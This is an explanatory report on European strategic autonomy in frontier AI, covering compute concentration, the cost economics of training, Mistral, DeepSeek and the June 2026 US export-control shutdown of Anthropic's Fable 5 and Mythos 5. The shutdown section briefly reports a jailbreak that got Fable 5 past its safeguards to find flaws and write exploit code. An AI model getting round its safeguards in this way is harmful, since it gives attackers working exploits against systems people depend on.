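# European strategic autonomy and cross-border collaboration in frontier AI

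## What do strategic autonomy and frontier AI mean?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a frontier model from two years ago may be ordinary today. A few companies in the United States and China build these models, and Europeans mostly use them as paying customers. Strategic autonomy is the ability to decide and act on important matters without another power being able to prevent it by withholding something. The European Union adopted the idea for its defence policy in 2013 and has since extended it to trade, energy and technology. For frontier AI, the practical questions are how far Europe can rely on models, chips and data centres that others control, and whether European countries, companies and laboratories should build more of their own together.

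### How a frontier model reaches its users

Training a frontier model requires advanced chips. American firms design most of these, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them, as Singh and Sengupta note in *Sovereign AI* (2025). An operator installs tens of thousands of the chips in a data centre, which provides the electricity, cooling and cabling they need to work as one machine. The developer's training software then gives the model enormous amounts of text, compares its prediction of each next fragment with the actual one, and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to make later predictions slightly better. This takes weeks or months. Further training makes the model follow instructions and refuse some of them. The finished model is a very large file of numbers. People in the field call the processing capacity used in training "compute" and measure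 it in chips, chip-hours or arithmetic operations.

Running the finished model for users is called inference, and it is separate from training. A user's question goes to a data centre, where chips use the model's parameters to produce an answer piece by piece and send it back. *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), from the European Parliament's research service, describes inference as less demanding than training, since a small language model can run on an ordinary computer and a large one on powerful servers or in the cloud. That is true of a single copy of a model, but a provider with millions of customers runs a great many copies at once.

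The developer keeps a model's parameters secret because anyone who had them could run the model, resell it or remove its safeguards. A customer abroad could in principle run the model at home with a copy of the parameters, but few customers own suitable servers. Customers therefore rent access through an API, an interface that lets one program call on another, and the provider charges by use. The customer gets a contract and the model's answers. The provider decides which version runs, who can use it and at what price, and it can withdraw access.

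ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sorts cloud services into basic processing and storage, platforms on which customers build their own applications, and finished applications such as office software. Customers who rent only processing and storage can at least choose which AI model to run. The largest providers are the hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run very large data centres and rent out the capacity.

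Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anybody with suitable hardware can download a copy that nobody can later recall. The holder still needs chips, electricity and engineers, and receives improvements only if the developer publishes them. Singh and Sengupta warn that foreign dependence can also return after a model is in service, through updates and connections to outside services.

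### How a defence term reached technology

The legal study *Strategic Autonomy* traces the term to military planning, particularly the French defence white paper of 1994, whose drafters used it in balancing the protection of national territory against operations abroad. The EU adopted the term in 2013. That July the Commission, the EU's executive, wrote that Europe must be able "to decide and to act without depending on the capabilities of third parties". Its communication, reprinted in the EU Institute for Security Studies' *Defence matters*, already listed access to critical technologies among the requirements for this. In December the EU's heads of state and government, meeting as the European Council (2013), wrote in a paragraph on the arms industry that a stronger industrial base could also enhance Europe's strategic autonomy and its ability to act with partners.

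The meaning then loosened. In 2016 the EU's Global Strategy made strategic autonomy an ambition for foreign policy generally, and that November ministers described it as acting autonomously when and where necessary, and with partners when possible. The Covid-19 pandemic turned attention to foreign supply chains. In October 2020 the European Council made achieving strategic autonomy "while preserving an open economy" a key objective. The European Commission's *Trade Policy Review* (2021) then built EU trade policy around "open strategic autonomy", the EU's capacity to decide for itself and to influence events abroad by taking the lead and working with other countries. The Commission's fact sheet *Open Strategic Autonomy* summarises this as cooperating wherever possible and acting alone wherever necessary.

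According to *EU trade policy between constitutional openness and strategic autonomy*, adding the word "open" to "strategic autonomy" changed very little. That seems right compared with the wording of 2016, but less so compared with that of July 2013. The Commission then treated dependence itself as the problem, but by 2021 it proposed to accept interdependence and manage it.

The Commission's digital strategy of February 2020, quoted in Sarkar's *Searching for European Alternatives* (2026), introduced a parallel term for technology, "technological sovereignty". It meant that Europe should develop and deploy its own key capacities and so depend less on other parts of the world for the most crucial technologies. The European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) now officially defines it as Europe's ability to "develop, control and scale"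 critical technologies, infrastructure, services and data while diversifying its suppliers and resisting foreign interference. The Commission rules out isolation and protectionism, but the same passage calls for more autonomy at each step of the digital supply chain and progress towards a full European technology stack, meaning every layer from chips to applications. These aims are in tension, and the definition does not specify how much Europe should make for itself.

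Public purchasing offices have also adopted the new vocabulary. Sarkar collected 22 decisions by European public bodies, from 2005 to 2025, to move away from market-leading software. Until about 2020, these bodies mostly cited cost or lock-in to one vendor, and afterwards they increasingly cited digital sovereignty. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein still cited cost alongside sovereignty in 2024. Sarkar chose the cases from web search results, so they show a change in the reasons officials give but not how common such switches are.

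### A hospital with a rented model

Officials often use "strategic autonomy" and "strategic sovereignty" interchangeably, and the European Parliament's *EU strategic autonomy 2013-2023* does so openly. To distinguish them, suppose a hospital in Ghent rents an American model to summarise patient records and draft discharge letters.

Belgium is sovereign over this hospital in the ordinary legal sense. Belgian and EU legislators decide what it may do with patient data and whom it may buy from. *Strategic Autonomy* distinguishes legal sovereignty, which concerns who holds authority, from strategic autonomy, which concerns the means of exercising it. If the provider ends the service, Belgian law remains fully in force, but the letters do not get written. The EU uses "technological sovereignty" to mean control over essential technologies or assured access to them, which is closer to strategic autonomy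 than to legal sovereignty.

Keeping the patient data in Belgium would not change this, because a foreign company can manage a data centre in Ghent. Singh and Sengupta distinguish data localisation, meaning rules on where data is stored, from control over the systems that store and process it.

Diversification protects against only some risks. A second contract with another American provider protects the hospital if the first provider goes bankrupt, suffers an outage or doubles its prices, but not if an order from Washington covers both. The second contract may also be of little use if switching is difficult. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, lists what leaving a cloud provider can involve: rewriting applications for a different interface, moving large datasets, replacing the systems that check identities and monitor performance, rebuilding whatever the customer had adapted, and retraining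 staff. The *Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty* (2026) makes ease of switching a criterion, calling for systems designed so that a user can change provider and technology "within reasonable time and financial expenditure".

Self-sufficiency would mean that Europe made everything the hospital needs, including the chips. Autonomy requires much less. If the hospital keeps an open-weight model on its own servers, has tested it on discharge letters and has staff who can run it, it can carry on after a cut-off, perhaps with somewhat worse letters. Its chips are still foreign, but the installed ones would keep working, and a halt in deliveries would cause problems only as they wore out or became outdated.

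The Commission argues against bringing all production home. According to its fact sheet, face masks ran short in the pandemic because demand rose beyond what the whole world could supply, and factories in Europe would have made no difference. This is a fair point about surges in demand, but it applies poorly when a supplier withdraws on a government's orders, because the customer then lacks a local alternative. In June 2026, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe could not afford to "depend on others for the technologies that keep our hospitals running", as Computer Weekly reported. Taken literally, that is a call for self-sufficiency, which the Commission's own text disclaims.

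Between full dependence and full self-sufficiency lies a range, and Singh and Sengupta, two researchers at the consultancy Accenture writing in a personal capacity, have tried to put it into mathematics. Their planner spends a budget on data, compute, models and local norms, which together make up a sovereignty score, and also picks a level of openness O between 0 (no foreign links) and 1. Openness brings a benefit g·ln(1 + kO), which grows ever more slowly, and an exposure cost p·O, which grows steadily. With a weight α on sovereignty and λ on risk, the best level is the one where a little more openness adds as much benefit as risk:

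O* = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k

A country that fears exposure more (a higher λ or p) should be less open, and one that gains more from foreign technology (a higher g) should be more open. A country should close completely only when the formula gives zero or less. The paper applies the formula to India and the Gulf states, but nobody has measured the parameters for Europe. The assumption of a steady exposure cost is also doubtful, because a hospital that loses its model loses it all at once.

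### Weaponised interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, gives the standard account of why a supplier's government would cut anyone off and what gives it the power to do so. International networks for payments, data or components tend to grow unevenly, because newcomers connect where most others already are. Eventually, much of the traffic runs through a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub, and agencies able to use it, then has two ways to put pressure on everyone who depends on the network.

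Whoever controls a network's hub can use it for surveillance by reading what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a single guard could watch every cell. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained records from SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between the world's banks, by serving demands on its American data centre. Whoever controls the hub can also cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. A chokepoint is a step with so few suppliers that whoever controls it can shut others out. In 2012, under American pressure and then an EU order, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, and Iran lost much of its access to international payments.

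A rented AI model is vulnerable to both. The Ghent hospital's questions contain patients' details and pass through machines owned by a company under American law. The Commission's 2026 communication lists "foreign jurisdictional data reach and surveillance" among the risks of foreign cloud services. A government order can also end access, as in June 2026, when US export controls led the American developer Anthropic to temporarily withdraw its two most advanced models. The Commission's research service, the JRC, also adopts the term in *Navigating Dependencies, Power, and Democratic Resilience in a Changing Global Order*.

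As Tran summarises the theory, actors at the centre of a network can turn asymmetric relationships into leverage. Two sides that need each other equally have little to threaten each other with. Europe can therefore improve its position by needing the hub less or by holding something that the hub's owner needs, which is what the Commission means by "strategic counterweights". The theory describes a capability but cannot predict when a government will use it. Using it gives the government's customers a reason to leave and costs its own companies money.

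### Whose autonomy, and who decides

Europeans have not settled who is supposed to become autonomous. In 2021, *Safeguarding European values with digital sovereignty* found that EU documents used "digital sovereignty" inconsistently and left it unclear whether the EU already had it. The Atlantic Council's *Digital sovereignty* (2026) still found no clear definition. The Commission's June 2026 proposal for a Cloud and AI Development Act, which covers data centres and cloud services, uses "sovereign" or "sovereignty" 72 times without defining it, according to Electron Libre's *72 mentions of "sovereignty," zero definitions*.

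The vagueness hides a disagreement over whose sovereignty counts. Suppose the Ghent hospital replaces its American model with a French one. The Belgian state no longer has to worry about the US government, and a European firm has gained a customer. But the patient, who may want to know what the model does with her records or to contest a mistake in them, is in about the same position as before. France and Germany define digital sovereignty as a capability of "the EU, a state, an administration, or a private organisation", which omits citizens, though elsewhere in the paper they call for better digital literacy and a say for workers' representatives. *Open but Not Powerless*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, includes people's rights and skills as one of four dimensions. A 2024 study by Daniel Mügge, reported by Tran, found that EU debate on AI sovereignty has generally put independence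 from foreign jurisdiction and competitiveness ahead of the sovereignty of citizens.

Defenders of the state-centred view can reply that rights are hard to enforce against a supplier that Europe cannot do without. The philosopher Luciano Floridi has similarly argued that dependence can limit the EU's ability to set and defend its own values. That is plausible, but independence only makes enforcement possible, and governments can also use it to exempt themselves from the rules. Csernatoni, in *The EU's AI Power Play* (2025), points out that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, excludes national-security uses after member states led by France pressed for looser rules. If Europe had its own frontier model but no oversight of how its police used it, it would be autonomous in the 2013 sense, but its citizens would hardly notice that autonomy.

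Whether the EU or its member states can act depends on the policy area. The Commission proposes EU laws, and for the Cloud and AI Development Act the elected Parliament and the Council of national ministers decide on an equal footing, according to the European Parliament's file on the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). In trade policy the Council can act without unanimity, which allows a fairly quick response to foreign coercion. Each member state is solely responsible for its national security and for decisions on its military capabilities. The EU can also set up a joint undertaking, a legal body through which the Union, member states and often companies fund and run a shared programme. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, for example, supports Europe's public supercomputers with EU and national money. The EU can therefore write the rules for the hospital's model, but each of the 27 governments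 decides which models its army and intelligence services use. Member states also control their own budgets, and France and Germany stated that their joint paper obliges no member state to invest.

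## Why can no single European country or company compete at the frontier alone?

A European government that funded its own frontier model would start far behind American companies, which own most of the world's AI chips and use income from existing customers to help buy more. Europe has good researchers, wealthy governments and a serious model developer in the French company Mistral, but no European organisation has a comparable combination of chips and paying customers.

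### Counting the world's AI chips

The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) put about 75% of the world's AI compute in the United States, 15% in China and 5% in the EU. The American and Chinese figures match a count by the research group Epoch AI for May 2025. Epoch AI listed the AI clusters (large groups of linked chips) it could find, estimated each one's computing power from its chips, and added up the results by country.

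*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the dataset covers only 10–20% of world capacity, though it treats the split between countries as broadly representative. The Federal Reserve (2026) used the same data and warned that the Chinese figures are lower bounds, partly because China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* counts AI compute another way, using customs and production data. These data suggest that 72% of the compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Both methods give a similar American share, but the Chinese share is less certain.

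Both counts show where chips are, but not who owns them. Epoch AI also tracks who buys the main AI chips and converts the totals into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. By this measure, five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips, which by Epoch AI's median estimate could make up a third of China's total.

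A region's share of AI compute also depends on the unit used. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project about Europe's future in AI, puts China at about 5% in H100-equivalents but 11.5% in gigawatts of electrical power, because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work. Europe mostly uses the same chips as the United States, so its share hardly depends on the unit. The forecast assumes that Europe now has about 5%, down from the 6–7% that analysts reported for early 2025. It projects that European capacity will grow from around 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031, but that Europe's share will then be only slightly above 5% because other regions are building just as fast.

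### Spending and models

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make $720–740 billion of capital investments in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), and Amazon alone plans $220 billion. The total is nearly three times the level of two years earlier (Chang, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, 2026). It excludes Oracle, so the common figure of "more than $700 billion" for all five hyperscalers is now a low estimate. Private investment, which is counted separately, came to almost $286 billion in American AI and $12.4 billion in Chinese AI in 2025, according to estimates in *Middle power AI agency* (Brookings, 2026), though the Chinese figure omits much state-directed funding.

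Only part of the $700 billion goes toward developing frontier models. Some of it pays for things other than AI, and much of the AI capacity serves cloud customers and the hyperscalers' own products. Epoch AI concludes that a lot of the world's AI compute is not used by the top frontier developers. A newcomer would have to match only what OpenAI or Anthropic uses, which is much less than the world total, although both companies have been increasing their compute faster than the world as a whole.

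Model rankings are similarly lopsided. The Intelligence Index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. In November 2026, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 59. In the October ranking by Artificial Analysis (2026), the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 46 points, and its developer had not yet released the weights. Mistral's best model has 26.

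Training compute shows the same pattern. The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train the notable models in an Epoch AI database, according to Poleg's tally. Other countries can still produce notable models. South Korea's science ministry, cited by Brookings, counts eight Korean ones for 2025, compared with 59 American and 35 Chinese. South Korea has a smaller economy than France, and its models do not match the best.

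### The arithmetic of fixed costs

Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. Economists call this a fixed cost. Serving users costs extra for each one, mainly in chip time and electricity. If F is the fixed cost per year, q the number of paying users and c the yearly cost of serving one more, the average cost per user is:

F/q + c

The annual cost of a cluster of 100,000 advanced chips is a reasonable example of F. According to Brookings, the EU wants up to seven AI gigafactories of at least this size for about €30 billion of public and private money. That is about €4.3 billion each, or more if it builds fewer. If a cluster costs €5 billion in round numbers, its chips stay competitive for four years, and electricity and staff add €250 million a year, then F is €1.5 billion a year. Suppose also that serving each user costs €50 a year.

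| Paying users | Fixed cost per user | Average cost per user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | €1,500 | €1,550 |
| 10 million | €150 | €200 |
| 100 million | €15 | €65 |
| 1 billion | €1.50 | €51.50 |

At a price p, the developer breaks even when it has F/(p − c) users. If it charges €100 a year, it needs 30 million users, about the combined population of Belgium and the Netherlands. A rival with 100 million users could cut its price to €70 and still make a profit. A newcomer with 10 million users would lose €130 on each of them if it charged €70.

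The German Research Foundation, the main funder of university research in Germany, gives out roughly €4 billion a year for all subjects, which is less than the cost of one cluster. Mistral raised €4.7 billion in its last two funding rounds, just about enough to buy the cluster if it spent the money on nothing else. But its revenue would not cover the €1.5 billion a year needed in the example to keep the cluster running. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that annualised revenue had passed $400 million, less than a quarter of that amount. Revenue had been growing very fast and is probably higher now.

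The fixed cost also rises from year to year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the world's stock of AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, after growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, each worth roughly two and a half H100s, would be about 1.5% of that stock, and less than 0.5% after another year of the same growth. Growth has slowed a little since then, but the computing power of the chips sold each quarter still doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI. If the cost of staying at the frontier tripled in two years, as hyperscaler spending almost has, the developer in the example would need 90 million users instead of 30 million.

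Free models make it even harder to break even. Rival providers can offer a good open-weight model for little more than c, which pulls p down towards c and sharply increases the number of users a developer needs to break even. A developer can charge a healthy margin only for whatever its model does better than the free ones. Brookings similarly argues that Chinese open-weight models weaken the commercial case for spending heavily on another general-purpose model. A European developer with a model slightly worse than the free Chinese ones would have to sell something else, such as security or European jurisdiction.

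The formula leaves out at least one thing in Europe's favour, which is that developers can rent clusters by the month. Renting turns part of F into a smaller and more flexible expense, but renting from an American hyperscaler would bring back the dependence that the effort was supposed to reduce.

### Customers, capital and researchers

The leading companies have a further advantage because their revenue pays for better models, which attract more customers. Epoch AI notes that growing revenue and investment have let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their compute faster than the rest of the world. A European developer starting without that revenue needs investors or taxpayers to cover its losses until it has enough customers.

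Those customers are hard to win even at home. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) cites web-traffic data from July 2025 in which ChatGPT had about 80% of the world's consumer chatbot market, while Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% in France. Those figures are more than a year old and exclude sales to businesses, where Mistral does better.

China is a partial exception. Its six leading AI firms earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI, but Chinese developers make the best open-weight models in the world. Weak revenue does not rule out good models, though it seems to make it difficult to have the very best one. Chinese firms can also draw on a very large home market and state-directed money.

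The EU has about 450 million inhabitants, a large enough market in theory for any company, but selling across it means dealing with different languages, national rules and public purchasing offices. Many buyers also already have contracts with American suppliers. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence told Kaufmann (*Europe races to close AI gap with the US*, 2026) that Europe needs a less fragmented and more uniformly regulated single market, and stronger demand for European products from local businesses and institutions. It also wants far more investment capital, along with data centres, energy and chips.

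Governments add to the fragmentation. Member states compete over where compute will be located, whose company will lead and who gets the jobs, which Brookings considers Europe's deeper problem. This competition keeps public projects small. According to Tan and colleagues, a typical one spends $30 million on a new model or $500 million on a data centre, and many of the models go unused. If seven countries each buy a seventh of a cluster, none of them can train a model that needs the whole cluster.

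The funding of Mistral, Europe's largest AI company, reflects the continent's shortage of risk capital. Samsung Electronics, a South Korean manufacturer, led Mistral's €3 billion funding round in September 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* that the other lead investors included the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the Commission set up so that large European technology companies would not have to raise money abroad. The fund has roughly €5 billion for all of European technology, about the price of the single cluster in the example.

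The evidence on researchers is less clear. The Paris Peace Forum counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as originating from or working in countries other than the United States and China. This shows that other countries produce excellent researchers, but it is weak evidence that they keep them, because the count would include a German who has worked in California for fifteen years. Tan and colleagues list a pay gap among the main obstacles. They also warn that a foreign company can buy a European laboratory, along with its staff, after public money has helped fund it. Their example is Silo, a Finnish company that used publicly funded supercomputers before the American chip designer AMD bought it.

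Money probably explains much of this loss. Researchers go where they can run large experiments, and a laboratory with more chips can offer that and a higher salary. Some come back. Mistral's three founders previously worked for Google DeepMind and Meta.

### Mistral in late 2026

Mistral is the best test of what a European company can do alone. It released a preview of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on 6 October 2026 and the weights on 29 October. The model has about a trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each fragment of text, which makes it cheaper to run than if it used them all. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres.

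The example cluster would have 26 times that many chips. By the estimates above, Europe as a whole has around 850,000 H100-equivalents, and training Large 4 used only about 1% of them. A European developer can use only part of Europe's 5% of world compute for a new model, because other companies and public institutions own most of it and need it for their own work.

Independent testers found Mistral's Large 4 respectable but well short of the frontier. *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) describes it as the best model from outside the United States and China. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) reports that it scored 26 on the current Intelligence Index, which placed it tenth of 23 models in one comparison. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60. The preview of Large 4 scored 38 on the previous version of the index, but that score is not comparable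 because Artificial Analysis has since introduced harder tests. The index weights its test results and counts the hardest tasks heavily, so a score of 26 against 60 does not mean that Large 4 is less than half as good.

Mistral calls Large 4 the best open model built in the West and offers it to businesses that worry about losing access to closed models (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). The qualifier "in the West" excludes the Chinese models that score higher. LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) judged that Large 4 cannot rival the models of Anthropic and OpenAI, and named its running cost as its biggest flaw. A high running cost means a high c in the formula, which adds to the average cost however many customers Mistral finds.

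About three more weeks of training after the preview raised the model's score on one coding test from 28% to 41%, according to Mistral. It also got the highest score of any model, 82%, on a test of reproducing and then repairing a real software vulnerability. Maier points out that several leading closed models scored near zero on this test because they refused the task. The score is therefore useful to a security team that needs a model that will do this work, but it is weak evidence that Mistral has overtaken any competitor.

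Mistral is well funded for a European company. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of €11.7 billion, in a round led by the Dutch machine maker ASML. A year later it raised €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* describes this as the largest equity round ever completed by a European technology company, and reports more than 125 large corporate customers, including Airbus and HSBC. The four American companies in Fitzgerald's table spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $2.3 billion a day. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of Mistral's €3 billion round in a day and a half.

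Mistral's independence also has limits. Brookings points to its growing reliance on Nvidia hardware and on Microsoft for financing and customers, and to its sale of computing capacity alongside its models. Selling capacity brings in revenue and may well be sensible, but Mistral can't train its own models on chips while customers are using them.

### DeepSeek's cheap model

In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released V3, a model competitive with leading American models of the time. DeepSeek reported a cost of $5.6 million for the final training run alone. If that were the whole cost, dozens of European universities could afford a frontier model, which would contradict much of the argument above.

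DeepSeek's technical report calculates the figure of about $5.6 million by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours, on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The report says this excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries and the upfront cost of buying the cluster. The hedge fund that backed DeepSeek had accumulated chips for years before V3.

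By the same multiplication, a far larger run of 100,000 chips for 90 days would cost $432 million at $2 per chip per hour. Newer chips cost more to rent, but Mistral could still pay for one such run from its last funding round. A single final run is only part of F, though. The developer also has to pay for the experiments that show what to train, for failed attempts and, soon afterwards, for the next model.

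DeepSeek shows that efficient methods can replace a good deal of hardware. Mistral trained Large 4 on more and newer chips than DeepSeek used for V3, but Large 4 still trails the leading Chinese open models of 2026. A lack of chips cannot be the only reason, although those newer Chinese models may have used far more compute than V3.

DeepSeek also had the advantage of following others. A follower knows which approaches worked and has a fixed level of performance to match for a few months. When Artificial Analysis moved its index to harder and mostly private tests in October 2026, the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. The earlier gap may have been small partly because the old tests no longer separated good models from very good ones. DeepSeek's current model is among the best open-weight models, but it is still at least 12 points behind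 the October leader.

The Paris Peace Forum cites DeepSeek and Mistral as proof that clever design can bring near-frontier performance at far lower cost. That was a fair assessment of DeepSeek in early 2025, but it is a generous one of Mistral in late 2026. DeepSeek is good evidence that a European company could get within about a year of the frontier on a modest budget, though it is weak evidence that one could lead.

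### Google DeepMind's London base

Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI laboratories and the developer of the Gemini models, has its headquarters in London. It started there in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. London is outside the EU, but DeepMind still shows that Europe's universities and working habits do not prevent frontier research.

DeepMind's case supports the argument about money, though. It reached its present position under Google, an American owner that plans to invest $195–205 billion in 2026 and can release a new model to its existing users immediately. Nobody can know whether DeepMind would have got as far on its own. Its location gives Britain jobs and expertise, but Google decides what happens to the models.

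### Could a government simply pay?

The strongest objection is that a country like Germany can evidently afford to train a very large model with public money. In March 2025 Germany changed its constitution to let the government borrow €500 billion for infrastructure and climate projects over twelve years. That averages about €42 billion a year, enough for eight of the example clusters each year.

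A government could even run the model at a loss. The yearly subsidy would be F − (p − c)q, the fixed cost minus the total margin from customers. With one cluster of 100,000 chips and 10 million users paying €100 a year, the subsidy would be €1 billion, a small sum for Germany. But a cluster of that size is now closer to the minimum needed to compete than to the frontier. With ten such clusters and the same customers, the subsidy would be €14.5 billion a year, which is a third of the average annual borrowing under the German fund and more than Belgium's defence budget. If costs kept rising as hyperscaler spending has, the subsidy would be several times higher before the first chips wore out.

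Money alone would also not produce a good developer. Tan and colleagues describe public laboratories that have some of the world's most powerful supercomputers but struggle with bureaucracy, legal caution and a lack of people who can turn a model into a product. Germany could buy F on the market, but it would still have to find q. German hospitals and carmakers will not switch to a worse model just because the taxpayer has paid for it.

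Joint EU borrowing would spread the cost, but Brookings argues that the obstacles to it are political and legal rather than financial. For instance, changes to the EU's long-term budget need unanimity. Germany would avoid that problem by acting alone, but it would have to justify spending the money on an AI model instead of the railways and bridges for which it changed its constitution.

Mistral cannot afford to compete at the frontier alone, at least with its present revenue and investors. Germany, and perhaps France, could probably get close to the frontier for a few years, but at a high price and with a serious risk of ending up with a model that few people use. For Belgium or Finland, competing alone is close to impossible. The Paris Peace Forum judged in November 2025 that several middle powers acting together could still afford frontier training, but that the window was closing. The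 formula supports the first part of that judgement if the partners pool both their spending and their demand. Partners who share a cluster pay F once and can combine their customers, but they save nothing if each also keeps funding a national model and tells its own ministries to use that one.

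## What can go wrong when a region relies on foreign AI models?

European organisations will keep renting American models for now, because no European developer has an equal one. They can lose access overnight, or get models later and in a weaker form than American customers do. Foreign authorities may obtain their data, prices may rise, and their access may become part of an unrelated dispute. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's 18-day shutdown in June 2026.

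### The shutdown of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software and writing code that exploits them. Instead of offering it to the public, Anthropic gave access through Project Glasswing to twelve launch partners and over 40 other organisations that maintain critical infrastructure, for defensive work only, according to CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*. Most participants were American, and no EU institution could see their findings. In the first month they found more than 10,000 serious flaws, some in software that European banks and governments use every day, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*.

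Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank pressed for access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and Commission officials flew to San Francisco to argue for it. By early June Anthropic had offered the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that they were still negotiating terms. Heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reported that one unresolved question was how much access Anthropic could have to EU systems while European officials used the model.

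On 9 June Anthropic released a successor in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are small AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. On Friday 12 June, at 11:21 pm Brussels time, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

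Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept working. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

The concern was a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used one to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit a flaw. Accounts of what happened next conflict. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix or withdraw the model and that Amodei had refused. Nachez's *The United States cuts off access to Anthropic's Fable 5* cites a source close to the company who said it had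 90 minutes to respond and no earlier warning. Anthropic later tested the technique on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that much weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic has an interest in that result, but if the result is correct, the shutdown kept very little from attackers.

European governments then had to negotiate with Washington over a private company's product. The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The EU held its own talks with the White House. At the G7 summit in Évian, leaders discussed a way around the block for "trusted partners", according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026). On 26 June Lutnick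 restored access to Mythos 5 for some trusted partners. All of them were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

### How a question to a chatbot became an export

American export controls normally work through published lists. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security names a product or technology, and anyone who wants to send it to certain countries must apply for a licence. The bureau can also bypass the lists by sending one company an "is-informed" letter, which notifies it that a particular export needs a licence. The company must comply from then on, without any published rule or consultation.

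If a company in California shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer on a work visa, US law treats this as a "deemed export" to India, even though nothing has left the country. Lutnick's letter could therefore apply to people inside Anthropic's own offices.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the letter's legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the government require a licence when an item might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave some factual basis for that worry. But the letter applied to every foreigner in the world, including nurses in Ghent, and the firm knows of no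 precedent for using the regulation so broadly.

Treating remote use of a model as an export was also new. An API customer receives the model's answers, not the model. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau had advised that using software in the cloud is not an export if the provider hands over no technology or source code. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the bureau regulate remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought the bureau lacked that power.

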